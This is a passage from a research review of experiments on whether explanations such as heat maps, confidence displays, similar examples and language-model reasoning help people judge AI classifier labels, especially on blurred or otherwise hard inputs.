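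Two features of the design limit what these figures can show about hard inputs. The researchers appear to have blurred only the version that participants saw, so the blur made the task harder for people but not for AlexNet, whereas dust on a camera lens would affect both. Participants also found the unclear photographs with right labels more familiar (an average rating of 41) than those with wrong labels (30), while the clear photographs differed by less than one point. Ingram and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the differences in trust and acceptance. The drop from 80 points to 29 is large enough that a real effect of clarity seems very likely, but its size is uncertain.

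Trust ratings followed the same pattern as acceptance but were less extreme. On unclear images, people trusted the classifier less after a right label and more after a wrong one than they did on clear images, so the gap in trust between right and wrong labels shrank from 48 points to 15. The researchers had expected this, partly because of a baggage-screening experiment that Merritt and colleagues published in 2013. In that experiment, trust in an automated scanner was highest when it was obviously performing well, lowest when it was obviously performing badly, and in between when cluttered bags made its performance hard to judge.

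It is less clear what these ratings measure. The instructions asked for trust in the classifier over the whole experiment, yet average ratings differed by almost 50 points depending on whether the latest label on a clear image was right. In the coloured-squares experiment by Holland and colleagues, trust ratings barely changed. The slider may explain part of this, because it returned to 50 after every photograph and participants used it just after rating the accuracy of the label they had seen. Many probably mixed their view of the classifier with their view of that one label.

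Participants' trust in the classifier sometimes differed from their acceptance of its labels. When AlexNet called a rowboat a speedboat, few participants accepted the label, but their trust stayed relatively high. They seem to have forgiven the mistake because it suggested that the classifier had recognised a boat and only got the type wrong. A label alone can therefore serve as a kind of explanation, provided the picture is clear enough for the operator to see what the classifier nearly got right.

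Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about their tendency to trust machines gave slightly higher trust ratings on unclear images and accepted slightly more correct labels. They did not accept more incorrect labels, so in this experiment a tendency to trust machines did not lead to overreliance, although the correlations were all weak.

Each participant worked with four versions of the screen. One showed only the label, and the other three also showed confidence as a percentage, as a colour (for low, medium or high), or as a bar graph of the five most probable labels. Ingram and colleagues expected the confidence displays to raise trust, especially on unclear images. Average trust ranged only from 45 with no display to 47 with the percentage, and the difference was not significant. The effect of the displays did not differ between clear and unclear images. Acceptance rates stayed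 between 45% and 47%.

Participants evidently paid attention to the confidence displays and liked them, but did not change what they did. They spent about three seconds longer on each image with the bar graph than with the label alone, and 93% named one of the three confidence displays as their favourite version. Ingram and colleagues suggest that the formats may have been hard to read, that people could often identify the objects without help, or that the classifier made so many errors that participants had already decided whether to trust it. The second suggestion explains the results well for the clear images but not for the blurred ones. Other tests of confidence displays have had more success.

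The researchers also proposed that an operator's ability to interpret the classifier's decisions would matter for trust, "particularly if the image is difficult to classify". They concluded that showing confidence figures alone may be the wrong approach, and that marking the parts of an image that resemble a typical example of the class may be better. The experiment could not test this hypothesis about explanations, because no version of the screen gave a reason for the label and nobody asked participants whether they understood the classifier.

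### Adding heat maps

In a follow-up experiment, 49 people checked 240 photographs with labels from a different network, SqueezeNet. They again saw four versions of the screen: the label alone, with a confidence display (a percentage and a bar graph), with a heat map, and with both. The classifier was right on 90% of images in half of the blocks and on 60% in the other half. After each label, participants rated their trust and whether they understood why the classifier had made its decision. The researchers asked them to judge whether the decision made sense given the features in the image, even if it was wrong.

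Heat maps slightly increased reported understanding. The average rating was 69 out of 100 with the bare label and 72 with both displays, the highest of the four versions. In pairwise comparisons, the heat map without the other display was the only version that scored significantly higher than the bare label, by at most about three points.

Whether the label was right made far more difference. Participants rated their understanding at about 81 or 82 for right labels and about 40 for wrong ones, and the classifier's overall reliability hardly mattered. Wrong labels may be harder to make sense of, but people may also say they understand a decision when they mean they agree with it. If so, a rating of understanding is a poor measure of whether a person has grasped the classifier's reasons, and it would be especially hard to interpret on a blurred image, where people often cannot tell whether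 to agree.

Greater understanding did not clearly change trust. Across the four versions, average trust ranged from 63 with the heat map alone to 65 with both displays, and the differences were not significant. The displays may have affected trust when the classifier was right only 60% of the time. In those blocks, average trust after a right label was 64 with both displays and 60 with the bare label. After a wrong label, it was 46 with both displays and 40 with the bare label. The test for an effect that depended on reliability was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

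Trust rose by about four points after right labels and six after wrong ones, so the gap between them narrowed slightly, from 20 points to 18. If the rise in trust is real, the displays made people more comfortable with an unreliable classifier without helping them notice its errors, much as the explanation did for the students looking for soldiers. But the change in the gap is tiny, and the researchers estimated that they might have needed about 108 participants, more than twice as many as they had, for a high-powered test of how the displays affect trust. The displays could therefore have had either a small benefit or a small harm.

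The classifier's record affected trust much more than anything on the screen. After a correct label, trust averaged 76 in the reliable blocks and 63 in the unreliable ones. After a wrong label, it averaged 57 and 43. Trust was therefore 13 or 14 points higher when reliability was 90% rather than 60%, while the best and worst screens differed by two points. Papenmeier and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with a text classifier, whose accuracy affected people's trust more than its explanations did.

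An operator learns how reliable a classifier is mainly by seeing which of its labels turn out to be right. This is possible with clear photographs of everyday objects, because anyone can see that a dog is not a chair. It is much harder with blurred photographs, so explanations might influence trust more there. Neither experiment measured what heat maps do when the operator can barely see the object. The earlier one combined blurred images with confidence displays, and the follow-up tested heat maps but no longer varied how clear the images were. The follow-up's main analyses covered trust, understanding, time and workload, but not how often operators accepted right and wrong labels, which would show whether heat maps helped them tell the two apart.

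## Experiments that vary both the input's difficulty and the explanation

To learn whether explanations do more good or more harm on hard inputs, researchers have to vary difficulty and explanation in the same experiment.

### Digits and reviews with three kinds of explanation

Cau and colleagues varied both the input's difficulty and the explanation with the handwritten digits described earlier, and again with 665 people who sorted Yelp reviews into good, average and bad. The screen showed the input, the classifier's label and either one of three kinds of explanation or none. About half of the labels shown were wrong, although the digit classifier was right on 99% of its test images and the review classifier on 78% of its test reviews. Each participant judged only one digit or review, so they had no chance to learn how often the classifier made mistakes.

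The researchers looked for hard inputs among 70 digits. They chose 60 because the network's estimated uncertainty was unusually high or low, and ten because they had missing strokes or an ambiguous shape. Thirty people labelled all 70, and a digit counted as hard for people if no more than 40% of them got it right. The limit for reviews was 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The official answer for a review came from its star rating, so some reviews may have counted as hard only because their wording didn't match their stars.

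The three kinds of explanation are named after kinds of reasoning. Inductive explanations showed participants the three most similar training examples, all from the class that the classifier had chosen, and participants had to infer the rule themselves. Abductive explanations marked the parts of the input that most influenced the label, using a heat map for digits and shaded words for reviews, and participants had to judge why those parts mattered.

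Deductive explanations gave the reason for the classifier's answer. For reviews, they listed the ten most important words for each of the three answers, with weights for and against. For digits, they were short sentences, such as "it is represented as a straight line" for a one. A second network, trained on captions the researchers wrote for each digit, generated these sentences. The captions described what a digit normally looks like, so if the classifier mistook a seven for a one, the participant could read that a one is a straight line.

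The table shows how each kind of explanation changed the odds, compared with no explanation. If half of the participants would accept a label without an explanation, the odds of acceptance are one to one. Multiplying those odds by 3.8 raises acceptance to 79%, and multiplying them by 0.3 lowers it to 23%. An answer counts as correct if the participant gave the right digit or sentiment, whether or not the classifier did. Asterisks mark effects that were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

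| | Similar examples | Highlighting | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits, low classifier uncertainty** | | | |
| Odds of accepting the label | × 3.8* | × 0.3* | × 1.0 |
| Odds of a correct answer | × 0.2* | × 0.9 | × 0.3* |
| **Digits, high classifier uncertainty** | | | |
| Odds of accepting the label | × 3.7* | × 5.3* | × 1.4 |
| Odds of a correct answer | × 2.9 | × 1.3 | × 2.2 |
| **Reviews, low classifier uncertainty** | | | |
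| Odds of accepting the label | × 1.1 | × 0.4* | × 1.0 |
| Odds of a correct answer | × 1.6 | × 1.4 | × 1.0 |
| **Reviews, high classifier uncertainty** | | | |
| Odds of accepting the label | × 2.8* | × 5.1* | × 2.7* |
| Odds of a correct answer | × 0.9 | × 1.8 | × 1.0 |

Similar examples led to the most overreliance. They did the most harm on digits that the network had labelled wrongly with low uncertainty, where they cut the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth of the odds without an explanation. When the network's uncertainty was high, examples still made people more likely to accept its label, but the odds of a correct answer rose. That rise was not significant after the correction and may be chance, but there is no sign here that examples did harm on digits that were hard for the network.

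Cau and colleagues conclude that examples consistently persuade people, with both digits and reviews. Their figures support this for digits. For reviews, examples had a clear effect only when the classifier's uncertainty was high, and highlighting then raised acceptance at least as much as examples did.

Highlighting made people less likely to accept labels when the classifier's uncertainty was low and more likely when it was high, the reverse of what a designer would want. This happened with both digits and reviews, and the researchers could not explain it.

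The choice of inputs may account for some of these results. For each kind of explanation, each combination of difficulty and correctness was tested with only one digit or review, and the inputs differed between kinds of explanation. If the wrong labels shown with examples happened to be more believable than those shown with heat maps, examples would look more persuasive than they are. Having 659 participants does not solve this problem, because the number of inputs is small.

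Participants' odds of answering correctly were about eleven times as high on digits that were easy for people as on hard ones, yet they accepted the classifier's labels about equally often on both. They accepted somewhat fewer labels on hard reviews than on easy ones. The researchers did not test whether explanations worked differently on inputs that were hard for people, so even this experiment does not show how an explanation affects an operator who cannot read the input.

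Participants who saw an explanation barely noticed when the classifier was unsure. Asked how confident it was, they judged it "not very confident" on 22% of the digits where its uncertainty was high and 16% of those where it was low. For reviews, the figures were 22% and 14%. This supports Cau and colleagues' advice to show uncertainty directly.

Participants were not much better at judging their own uncertainty. Only 35% of participants given a hard digit, and 14% of those given a hard review, said they were not very confident in their answer. Of the 215 who were very confident about a hard digit, 92 were wrong, as were 211 of the 284 who were very confident about a hard review. An operator who doesn't realise that an input is hard has little reason to study the explanation.

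Explanations did not save time either. The median time for digits was 75 seconds without an explanation and about 190 with one, though extra questions about the explanation probably caused part of the increase. In the cost-benefit model, explanations that take longer to read than the input give people little reason to check.

### Examples that make mistakes look reasonable

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested example-based explanations with a better comparison. They used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits that Cau and colleagues also used. In two experiments with 349 people, some participants saw each digit with its three most similar training images, while others saw it with three unrelated digits. Everyone rated how correct the classifier's label was, from 1 to 5. The wrong labels were real mistakes by the classifier. In one case it had labelled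 a six as a zero, and the examples were training images of zeros that looked like sixes.

Examples made the classifier's mistakes seem a little more correct. Ratings of wrong labels averaged 1.82 with examples and 1.62 without them in one experiment, and 1.40 with and 1.24 without in the other. Ratings of right labels hardly changed. In the experiment with the larger effect, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong labels narrowed from 3.05 points to 2.91.

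This effect is much weaker than the one Cau and colleagues found. Participants still firmly rejected the wrong labels, as expected of people who have read digits since childhood. Their slightly milder ratings may also have been reasonable, because misclassifying a six that resembles many zeros is an understandable mistake. But the same leniency could lead an operator to accept a wrong label on an input that is harder to read.

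The classifier's error rate significantly affected participants' answers to a trust questionnaire, but examples did not. People who saw the classifier err on 3% or 4% of digits trusted it more than those who saw higher error rates. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier's record affects trust more than its explanations do.

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested whether examples cause more trouble when participants cannot read the digits. They showed 96 English speakers two sets of handwritten digits, the familiar kind and the digits of Kannada, a language of southern India. Before each set, participants saw a standard image of every digit with its name. They then judged 21 of the network's labels, 12 right and 9 wrong, each shown with three similar training images. The Kannada digits were unfamiliar to the participants but not to the network,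 which had trained on them and classified them about as accurately as the familiar digits.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

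Excluding neutral ratings, participants judged 23% of the wrong labels to be right on familiar digits and 57% on Kannada digits, so discrimination fell from about 77 percentage points to about 33, mostly because of overreliance. Participants spent about 15 seconds on a wrong label in both sets, so they did not make up for their lack of knowledge by looking longer.

Asking operators whether an explanation helps can be misleading. Participants rated the examples as quite helpful for wrong Kannada labels, even though they missed more than half of the mistakes. Their trust in the classifier did not differ significantly between the two sets.

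Ford and Keane conclude that examples helped people recognize correct labels on unfamiliar digits but did not help them find mistakes. Their experiment can't establish either point, because every participant saw examples. Without examples, participants might have done worse, because they would have had only one standard image of each digit for comparison. They might also have done better, because three similar images with the same label can make a mislabeled digit look like a normal variation in handwriting.

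### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compares a task that most people can do with one that most people cannot, and includes a group without explanations. In the experiment, 320 people accepted or rejected labels on photographs. Half saw images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of mostly everyday things, and the other half saw dogs of 120 breeds. The classifier, ResNet-34, was right on 73% of the ImageNet photographs, well below what later networks achieve.

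Everyone saw the label, the classifier's confidence as a percentage, a short definition of the class and three sample photographs of it. One group saw nothing more. Other groups also saw either the three training photographs from the predicted class that most resembled the input or one of two kinds of heat map. Grad-CAM, which Cau and colleagues used for digits, relies on gradients. Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of the image that best supports the label. Another group saw a map of the most prominent object in the photograph, which a separate network made without using the classifier.

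The researchers chose equal numbers of photographs with right labels, photographs with wrong labels, and "adversarial" photographs, altered almost invisibly to make the classifier go wrong. The classifier was therefore right on only a third of the images. On ImageNet, people made the right decision 72.4% of the time with the label and confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM heat maps and 76.1% with examples. They did significantly better with examples than with Grad-CAM. On dogs, however, people scored 61.7% without an explanation, 60.6% with Grad-CAM, 57.2% with examples and 56.7% with extremal perturbation. The drops with examples and extremal perturbation were statistically significant, but the drop with Grad-CAM was not.

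An appendix by Nguyen and colleagues gives separate results for right and wrong labels on the unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, examples raised acceptance of right labels from 86% to 89% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 39% to 37%, so discrimination rose from 46 points to 53. On dogs, examples raised acceptance of right labels from 75% to 80%, but they also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 58% to 67%, so discrimination fell from 17 points to 13. This is the same effect that explanations had on the invented operator in the first section.

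The photographs explain much of the contrast. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the examples showed lorikeets, and the bee-eater clearly lacked their blue and orange pattern. When it called an Eskimo dog a malamute, the examples showed malamutes, which look nearly the same to anyone who doesn't know dogs. In Fok and Weld's terms, people could use the examples to verify the classifier's label for the bird but not for the dog.

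The researchers also sorted the photographs by difficulty, using the classifier's confidence. Easy photographs had high confidence in a right label or low confidence in a wrong one. Hard photographs had misleading confidence figures, either below 30% for a right label or at least 80% for a wrong one. Medium photographs had a confidence between 40% and 60%. The next table gives discrimination in percentage points, calculated from the acceptance rates in the appendix.

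| | No explanation | Grad-CAM heat map | Extremal perturbation heat map | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 71 | 76 | 84 | 85 |
| ImageNet, medium | 48 | 51 | 42 | 42 |
| ImageNet, hard | 19 | 19 | 16 | 29 |
| Dogs, easy | 54 | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| Dogs, medium | 7 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Dogs, hard | −10 | −21 | −14 | −21 |

Difficulty mattered far more than the explanation. On hard dog photographs, people accepted wrong labels more often than right ones (negative discrimination). Most participants could not tell the breeds apart, so they probably followed the confidence figure, which the researchers had made sure was misleading. None of the explanations corrected this, and they may have made it worse. On hard ImageNet photographs, people could use their own knowledge, and examples may have helped them further. Each figure in the table is based on about 200 decisions, so differences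 of about ten points between explanations could easily be due to chance.

Some of the ImageNet photographs were ambiguous, which complicates the results for medium difficulty. The researchers reviewed the mistakes people made at that difficulty when shown examples, and judged that about 63% involved a debatable official answer. For one photograph of a spider on its web, the official answer was "spider web", but people who were shown similar spiders accepted the classifier's label for the spider. The researchers counted this as overreliance, though few operators would call it a mistake.

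Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on dogs if easy, medium and hard photographs appeared as often as they do in the full collection, without adversarial images. Estimated accuracy was 76.5% with no explanation and 82.9% with examples. On this estimate, examples were the best option for dogs, although they had been among the worst in the experiment. Most photographs in the collection are easy and most of their labels are right, so accepting more labels raises accuracy. With the same weighting, accepting every label without checking any would have scored 82.5%, about the same as people scored with examples.

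### Explanations that fail on hard images

Heat maps did little to improve discrimination on dog images because they mostly failed to mark the features that distinguish breeds. According to Nguyen and colleagues, they often highlighted a dog's whole face or a large part of its body. A map that highlights the whole face could fit either an Eskimo dog or a malamute, just as the map for the ambiguous digit could fit either a four or a nine.

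The map of the most prominent object is a useful check because it contained no information about the classifier's reasons. Discrimination on dogs was still 17 points with it, the same as with Grad-CAM and higher than with extremal perturbation. People who saw this map also rejected more labels than any other group, apparently because it looked poor, which made them better at catching wrong labels and worse at accepting right ones. People are probably reacting to how convincing a map looks, since one unrelated to the classifier worked as well as a real explanation.

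Another problem is that degrading an image can change its heat map. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) compared heat maps for increasingly blurred photographs with those for the originals. As the blur increased, the maps drifted away from the object. In a photograph of a man with a fish, the map for the label "fish" moved from the fish to the man. Maps also drifted when the researchers shifted an image's colours or made a daytime scene look like night, although colour changes affected them less than blur did.

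Training the classifier on blurred photographs made its labels more accurate, but its heat maps still drifted. An engineer who improves a classifier's accuracy on dusty frames this way cannot assume that its explanations have improved too.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people notice that heat maps get worse when they are calculated from blurred photographs. Thirty-two participants first looked at a clear photograph with its correct label and marked the squares of a grid that mattered most for that label. They then saw the photograph again, often blurred, with several heat maps. Maps calculated from the blurred photograph matched the squares participants had marked only 21% to 44% as well as maps calculated from the clear one. Participants also rated how well each map represented the label on a ten-point scale. Maps from clear photographs averaged 7.8, and maps from blurred photographs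 averaged between 3.1 and 5.0.

All the labels in this test were correct, so the drifting maps made correct labels look poorly supported. That would push an operator towards underreliance, whereas most other experiments in this section found overreliance. An analyst who sees the label "supply truck" on a dusty frame, with a map that highlights the road, might reject a correct label.

The researchers also built a network that corrects for the drift. They trained it on pairs of clear and blurred photographs to label the blurred one correctly and to produce the heat map that an ordinary network gave for the clear one. Participants rated the corrected maps between 6.0 and 7.2 on blurred photographs. In a second study, in which people saw the blurred photograph before the clear one, the corrected maps improved their performance, and they found them more helpful.

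Zhang and colleagues call these maps more "faithful", but by this they mean closer to the map for the clear photograph. They acknowledge that the drifting map does show what an ordinary network relies on in the blurred photograph. If that network labels a photograph "fish" because of the man, the odd-looking map is an accurate warning. The corrected network may really rely on more relevant parts of the photograph, since its labels also became more accurate. But training a map to match what people expect could also make it look sensible when the label is wrong, and this would not show up in ratings of maps for correct labels.

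### Operators who enjoy thinking hard

People in these experiments may differ in ways that the averages don't show. One possible difference is in "need for cognition", psychologists' term for a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort. Under the cost-benefit model, people with a high need for cognition should find checking less burdensome, so they should benefit more from an explanation and catch more mistakes.

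Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found signs of the opposite. They reanalysed data from 242 people in two of their earlier studies, one on approving loans and one on screening job applicants. Participants decided whether to approve each application after seeing a classifier's recommendation, its confidence and an explanation. Some saw a "local" explanation, which showed how much each detail of that application, such as credit history, counted for or against it. Others saw a "model-centric" explanation, which summarised the classifier's behaviour as rules or general patterns.

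When the recommendation was right, the odds of a correct decision were 2.8 times as high with high classifier confidence and about 1.5 times as high with a local explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the classifier's confidence was low, the effect of the explanation depended on the person's need for cognition. Among people with a low need for cognition, about 28% followed the wrong recommendation with a model-centric explanation and 11% with a local one. Among people with a high need for cognition, 17% followed it with a model-centric explanation and about 24% with a local one.

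Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engage more deeply with the details of an explanation and may convince themselves that a wrong recommendation is right. Concrete details may help less analytical people keep to the evidence. If this is right, thinking harder helps operators catch a mistake only when the explanation contains something that could expose it. Otherwise, they may just think of more reasons to agree.

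The evidence for this reversal is thin. It comes from 133 decisions and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041). The percentages also do not match the paper's statistical model. The model's published coefficients imply that well over half of participants in the job-screening study followed the wrong recommendation, whichever explanation they saw. The effect has the same direction in both sets of figures, but its size is unclear. The analysis also left out people who saw no explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

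## Experiments on whether an explanation can be checked

Few of the heat maps and examples that researchers tested on digits, dogs and everyday objects contained anything that would reveal a wrong label. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed explanations that would always reveal a wrong answer, and showed them to people solving mazes, for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They were testing their cost-benefit model, in which people check an AI's answer only if checking seems worth the effort.

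### Five studies with mazes

Each maze had a starting point and four exits, only one of which connected to the start. Easy mazes had 10 squares on each side, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). The 731 participants were online workers in the United States. They practised with feedback and then worked without it, so they could not count the AI's mistakes.

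In the first study, 340 people saw either the suggested exit alone or the exit with the AI's route drawn across the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the drawn route always went through a wall. Without the route, people accepted far more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Drawing the route made no observable difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard ones it reduced overreliance and people chose the right exit more often.

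Later studies varied the explanation and the pay. The table shows how many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were in the first condition than in the second. These ratios are correct only if the paper's estimates are log-odds, as their size implies.

| Comparison | Mazes | People | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit alone, against drawn route | Easy | 170 | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
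| Exit alone, against drawn route | Medium | 170 | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Exit alone, against drawn route | Hard | 170 | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| Written directions, against drawn route | Medium | 170 | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
| Written directions, against drawn route | Hard | 170 | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| Exit alone, against drawn route, with bonuses | Hard | 114 | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |
| 1-cent bonus, against 50-cent bonus | Hard | 114 | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

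An odds ratio of 5.7 is a large effect. If people accepted half of the wrong suggestions without the route, they would accept about 15% with it. The results for the smaller mazes are less informative. The estimate for medium mazes suggests a benefit. The interval for easy mazes includes both a large benefit and a large harm, and people probably accepted too few wrong suggestions on these mazes for any explanation to make much difference.

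The second study replaced the drawn route with written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which gave the same kind of information but made participants trace each step across the grid themselves. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), the directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. They did not noticeably increase it either, which is some evidence that an explanation does not always make people trust an answer more.

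The third study, with hard mazes and 31 new participants, was designed to make mistakes as obvious as possible. For 16 participants, the route stopped when it hit a wall. For the other 15, it continued past the wall in blue, and nobody in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is very small, with about 45 wrong suggestions in all. The colour change also effectively marks the answer as wrong, and software that could detect its own mistake this way could withdraw the answer instead. The study shows that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but it doesn't show that a real classifier could warn them so clearly.

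In the fourth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. The larger bonus reduced overreliance, as the model predicts. At these sums, though, the drawn route seems to have reduced it more, by making the answer easier to check.

The fifth study measured how much people would give up to see an explanation. Seventy-six people repeatedly chose between receiving 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and receiving fewer credits with an explanation as well. The smaller payment was adjusted after each choice towards the amount at which the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for the drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. The sums were trivial, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most, but people valued explanations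 most where the model predicts they would.

The researchers had first tried the idea on a reading task, in which the AI answered a question about a passage and highlighted its answer in the text. The effect did not appear large, and they stopped early. They suspected that even the longer, five-paragraph passages were too easy to skim. The maze results are convincing for mazes, but the researchers chose that task after a more everyday one had not worked.

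Easy checking may also be insufficient when operators can see how their colleagues behave. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found in a simulation that reducing the effort needed to check answers did not by itself prevent collective overreliance, because simulated users still copied others who accepted answers unchecked. Making checks visible to others worked better. The simulation does not show how strongly real operators influence one another.

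### How a maze differs from a blurred or ambiguous image

People are tempted to accept the AI's answer on both hard mazes and blurred frames, because both are difficult to work out alone. But the AI was right on 80% of mazes of every size, so the hard mazes were hard only for people. A classifier is often less accurate on blurred frames, so the operator has more mistakes to catch.

Blur hides details that could settle an image's label. An ambiguous image can support two labels, so a sound argument for one does not establish that it is the right one. The maze studies therefore show that people will use an explanation that lets them check a hard answer quickly, but they do not show how to build such an explanation for photographs.

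### How people notice an unreliable label

An operator who cannot check a label directly may still notice signs that the classifier is unreliable on that kind of input. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud as they decided whether to follow a classifier. Half used facts such as age, occupation and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read a person's online biography and chose that person's profession from five options.

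Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the classifier's labels, which were right on 10 of the 16. Half of the labels came with an explanation based on features, either a bar chart of how much each fact counted for or against a high income, or coloured highlighting of the important words in the biography. The other half came with the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with both the classifier's label and the true answer.

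Chen and colleagues identified three ways participants came to overrule the classifier. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer. One ignored the classifier because they knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Others found a fault in the explanation, such as too little weight on a person's age. Others noticed a sign that the classifier was unreliable on cases like the one they were judging. An operator who knows little about the subject, or cannot make out the input, has to depend mostly on such signs of unreliability.

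The table shows how often participants gave the right answer, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Alone | Label and features | Label and similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, classifier right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, classifier wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies, classifier right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies, classifier wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

When shown similar cases, participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks, more often than when they worked alone (60% or 61%) and more often than the classifier (62.5%). When shown features, they were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on biographies. The income task had only two possible answers, so discrimination can also be calculated from these figures. It was 4 percentage points with features and 29 with similar cases.

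Nearly all of the advantage of similar cases over features came from 23 decisions in which participants could see that the classifier had mislabelled both neighbours. The classifier was also wrong about the new case in all 23, and participants gave the right answer in 20. On the other 55 wrong labels shown with similar cases, they gave the right answer only 14 times (25%), little better than the 16 of 78 (21%) they got right with features. The examples therefore served more as a record of the classifier's accuracy on similar inputs than as a reason for its label.

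A few participants did learn something about the case itself. One was unsure about an organisation in a biography. They saw it again in one of the examples, realised it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher".

Features rarely gave such a clear warning. The nearest equivalent was a chart in which the evidence for and against the label was almost balanced, but few participants commented on it. Highlighting also interfered with people's own reading. One participant said the display led them to scan the coloured words instead of reading the text. In ten cases, participants identified a profession correctly on their own but got it wrong after seeing the label and highlighting. In four of those, they accepted the label even though they disagreed with the explanation.

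People were poor judges of which explanation helped them. Eleven preferred features and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred features did better with similar cases.

Chen and colleagues treat their figures as exploratory, and each percentage for wrong labels shown with an explanation is based on only 39 decisions. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. Nobody saw the label without an explanation, so the high overreliance in the features condition could come from the label itself. The comparison between features and similar cases is more informative, because the same people used both.

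The researchers also report that the five participants who did worst alone improved from 44% to 52% with similar cases. People selected for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway, so this improvement may not mean that similar cases help with hard inputs.

### When examples make wrong labels more convincing

Other experiments found that examples increased overreliance. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared explanations that used features, examples or both with advice that had no explanation. None of the explanations improved the reliance of their 274 participants. Participants relied more on wrong advice when the display included examples, although these displays seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. Cau and colleagues likewise found that examples were especially persuasive on handwritten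 digits.

The way researchers chose the examples probably explains part of the difference. In the experiments by Cau and colleagues on digits and by Nguyen and colleagues on dog breeds, every example came from the class the classifier had picked. An operator could doubt the label if the examples looked unlike the input, but would never see a similar image from another class. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the examples could contradict the label and also showed the classifier's past mistakes.

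Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why an experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over features. The experiment used only examples that the model had predicted correctly, one from the predicted class and one from another class, so participants never saw the model fail on a case like the one they were judging.

But contradictory examples do not always help. Casolin and colleagues describe a bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. An example that contradicts the label helps only if it appears more often with wrong labels than with right ones. In the income and biography tasks, two mislabelled neighbours never appeared with a right label.

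This signal may be harder to provide with a modern image classifier. Large networks often label nearly all their training images correctly, so engineers would have to look for similar images in a separate labelled set. An analyst could then see, for example, that the classifier had mislabelled three of the five most similar dusty frames. If a vehicle were unlike anything in that set, even the nearest images would be too different to help the analyst much in judging the new label.

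### Reasons written by language models

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations written by language models for mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem.

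Each of the 125 participants judged whether the AI's answer was right on eight problems, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The AI was right on four of the eight. Its answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and participants saw them in one of five forms:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning, the text it produced while working on the problem
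- the answer with a summary of that reasoning
- the answer with an argument for it, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards

The researchers fixed the share of wrong answers at half, so it matters little here that newer models would get fewer of these problems wrong. The table gives acceptance rates, discrimination in percentage points, and the share of explanations that participants rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

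| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 | – |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 | 57% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 | 64% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 16 | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 72% |

Palod and colleagues found that people told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with none, and just as well with the full reasoning as with the arguments for and against. The researchers conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell the difference and that the other explanations merely persuaded them, but their figures do not support such a sharp contrast. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation, and ranged from 41% to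 44% with explanations.

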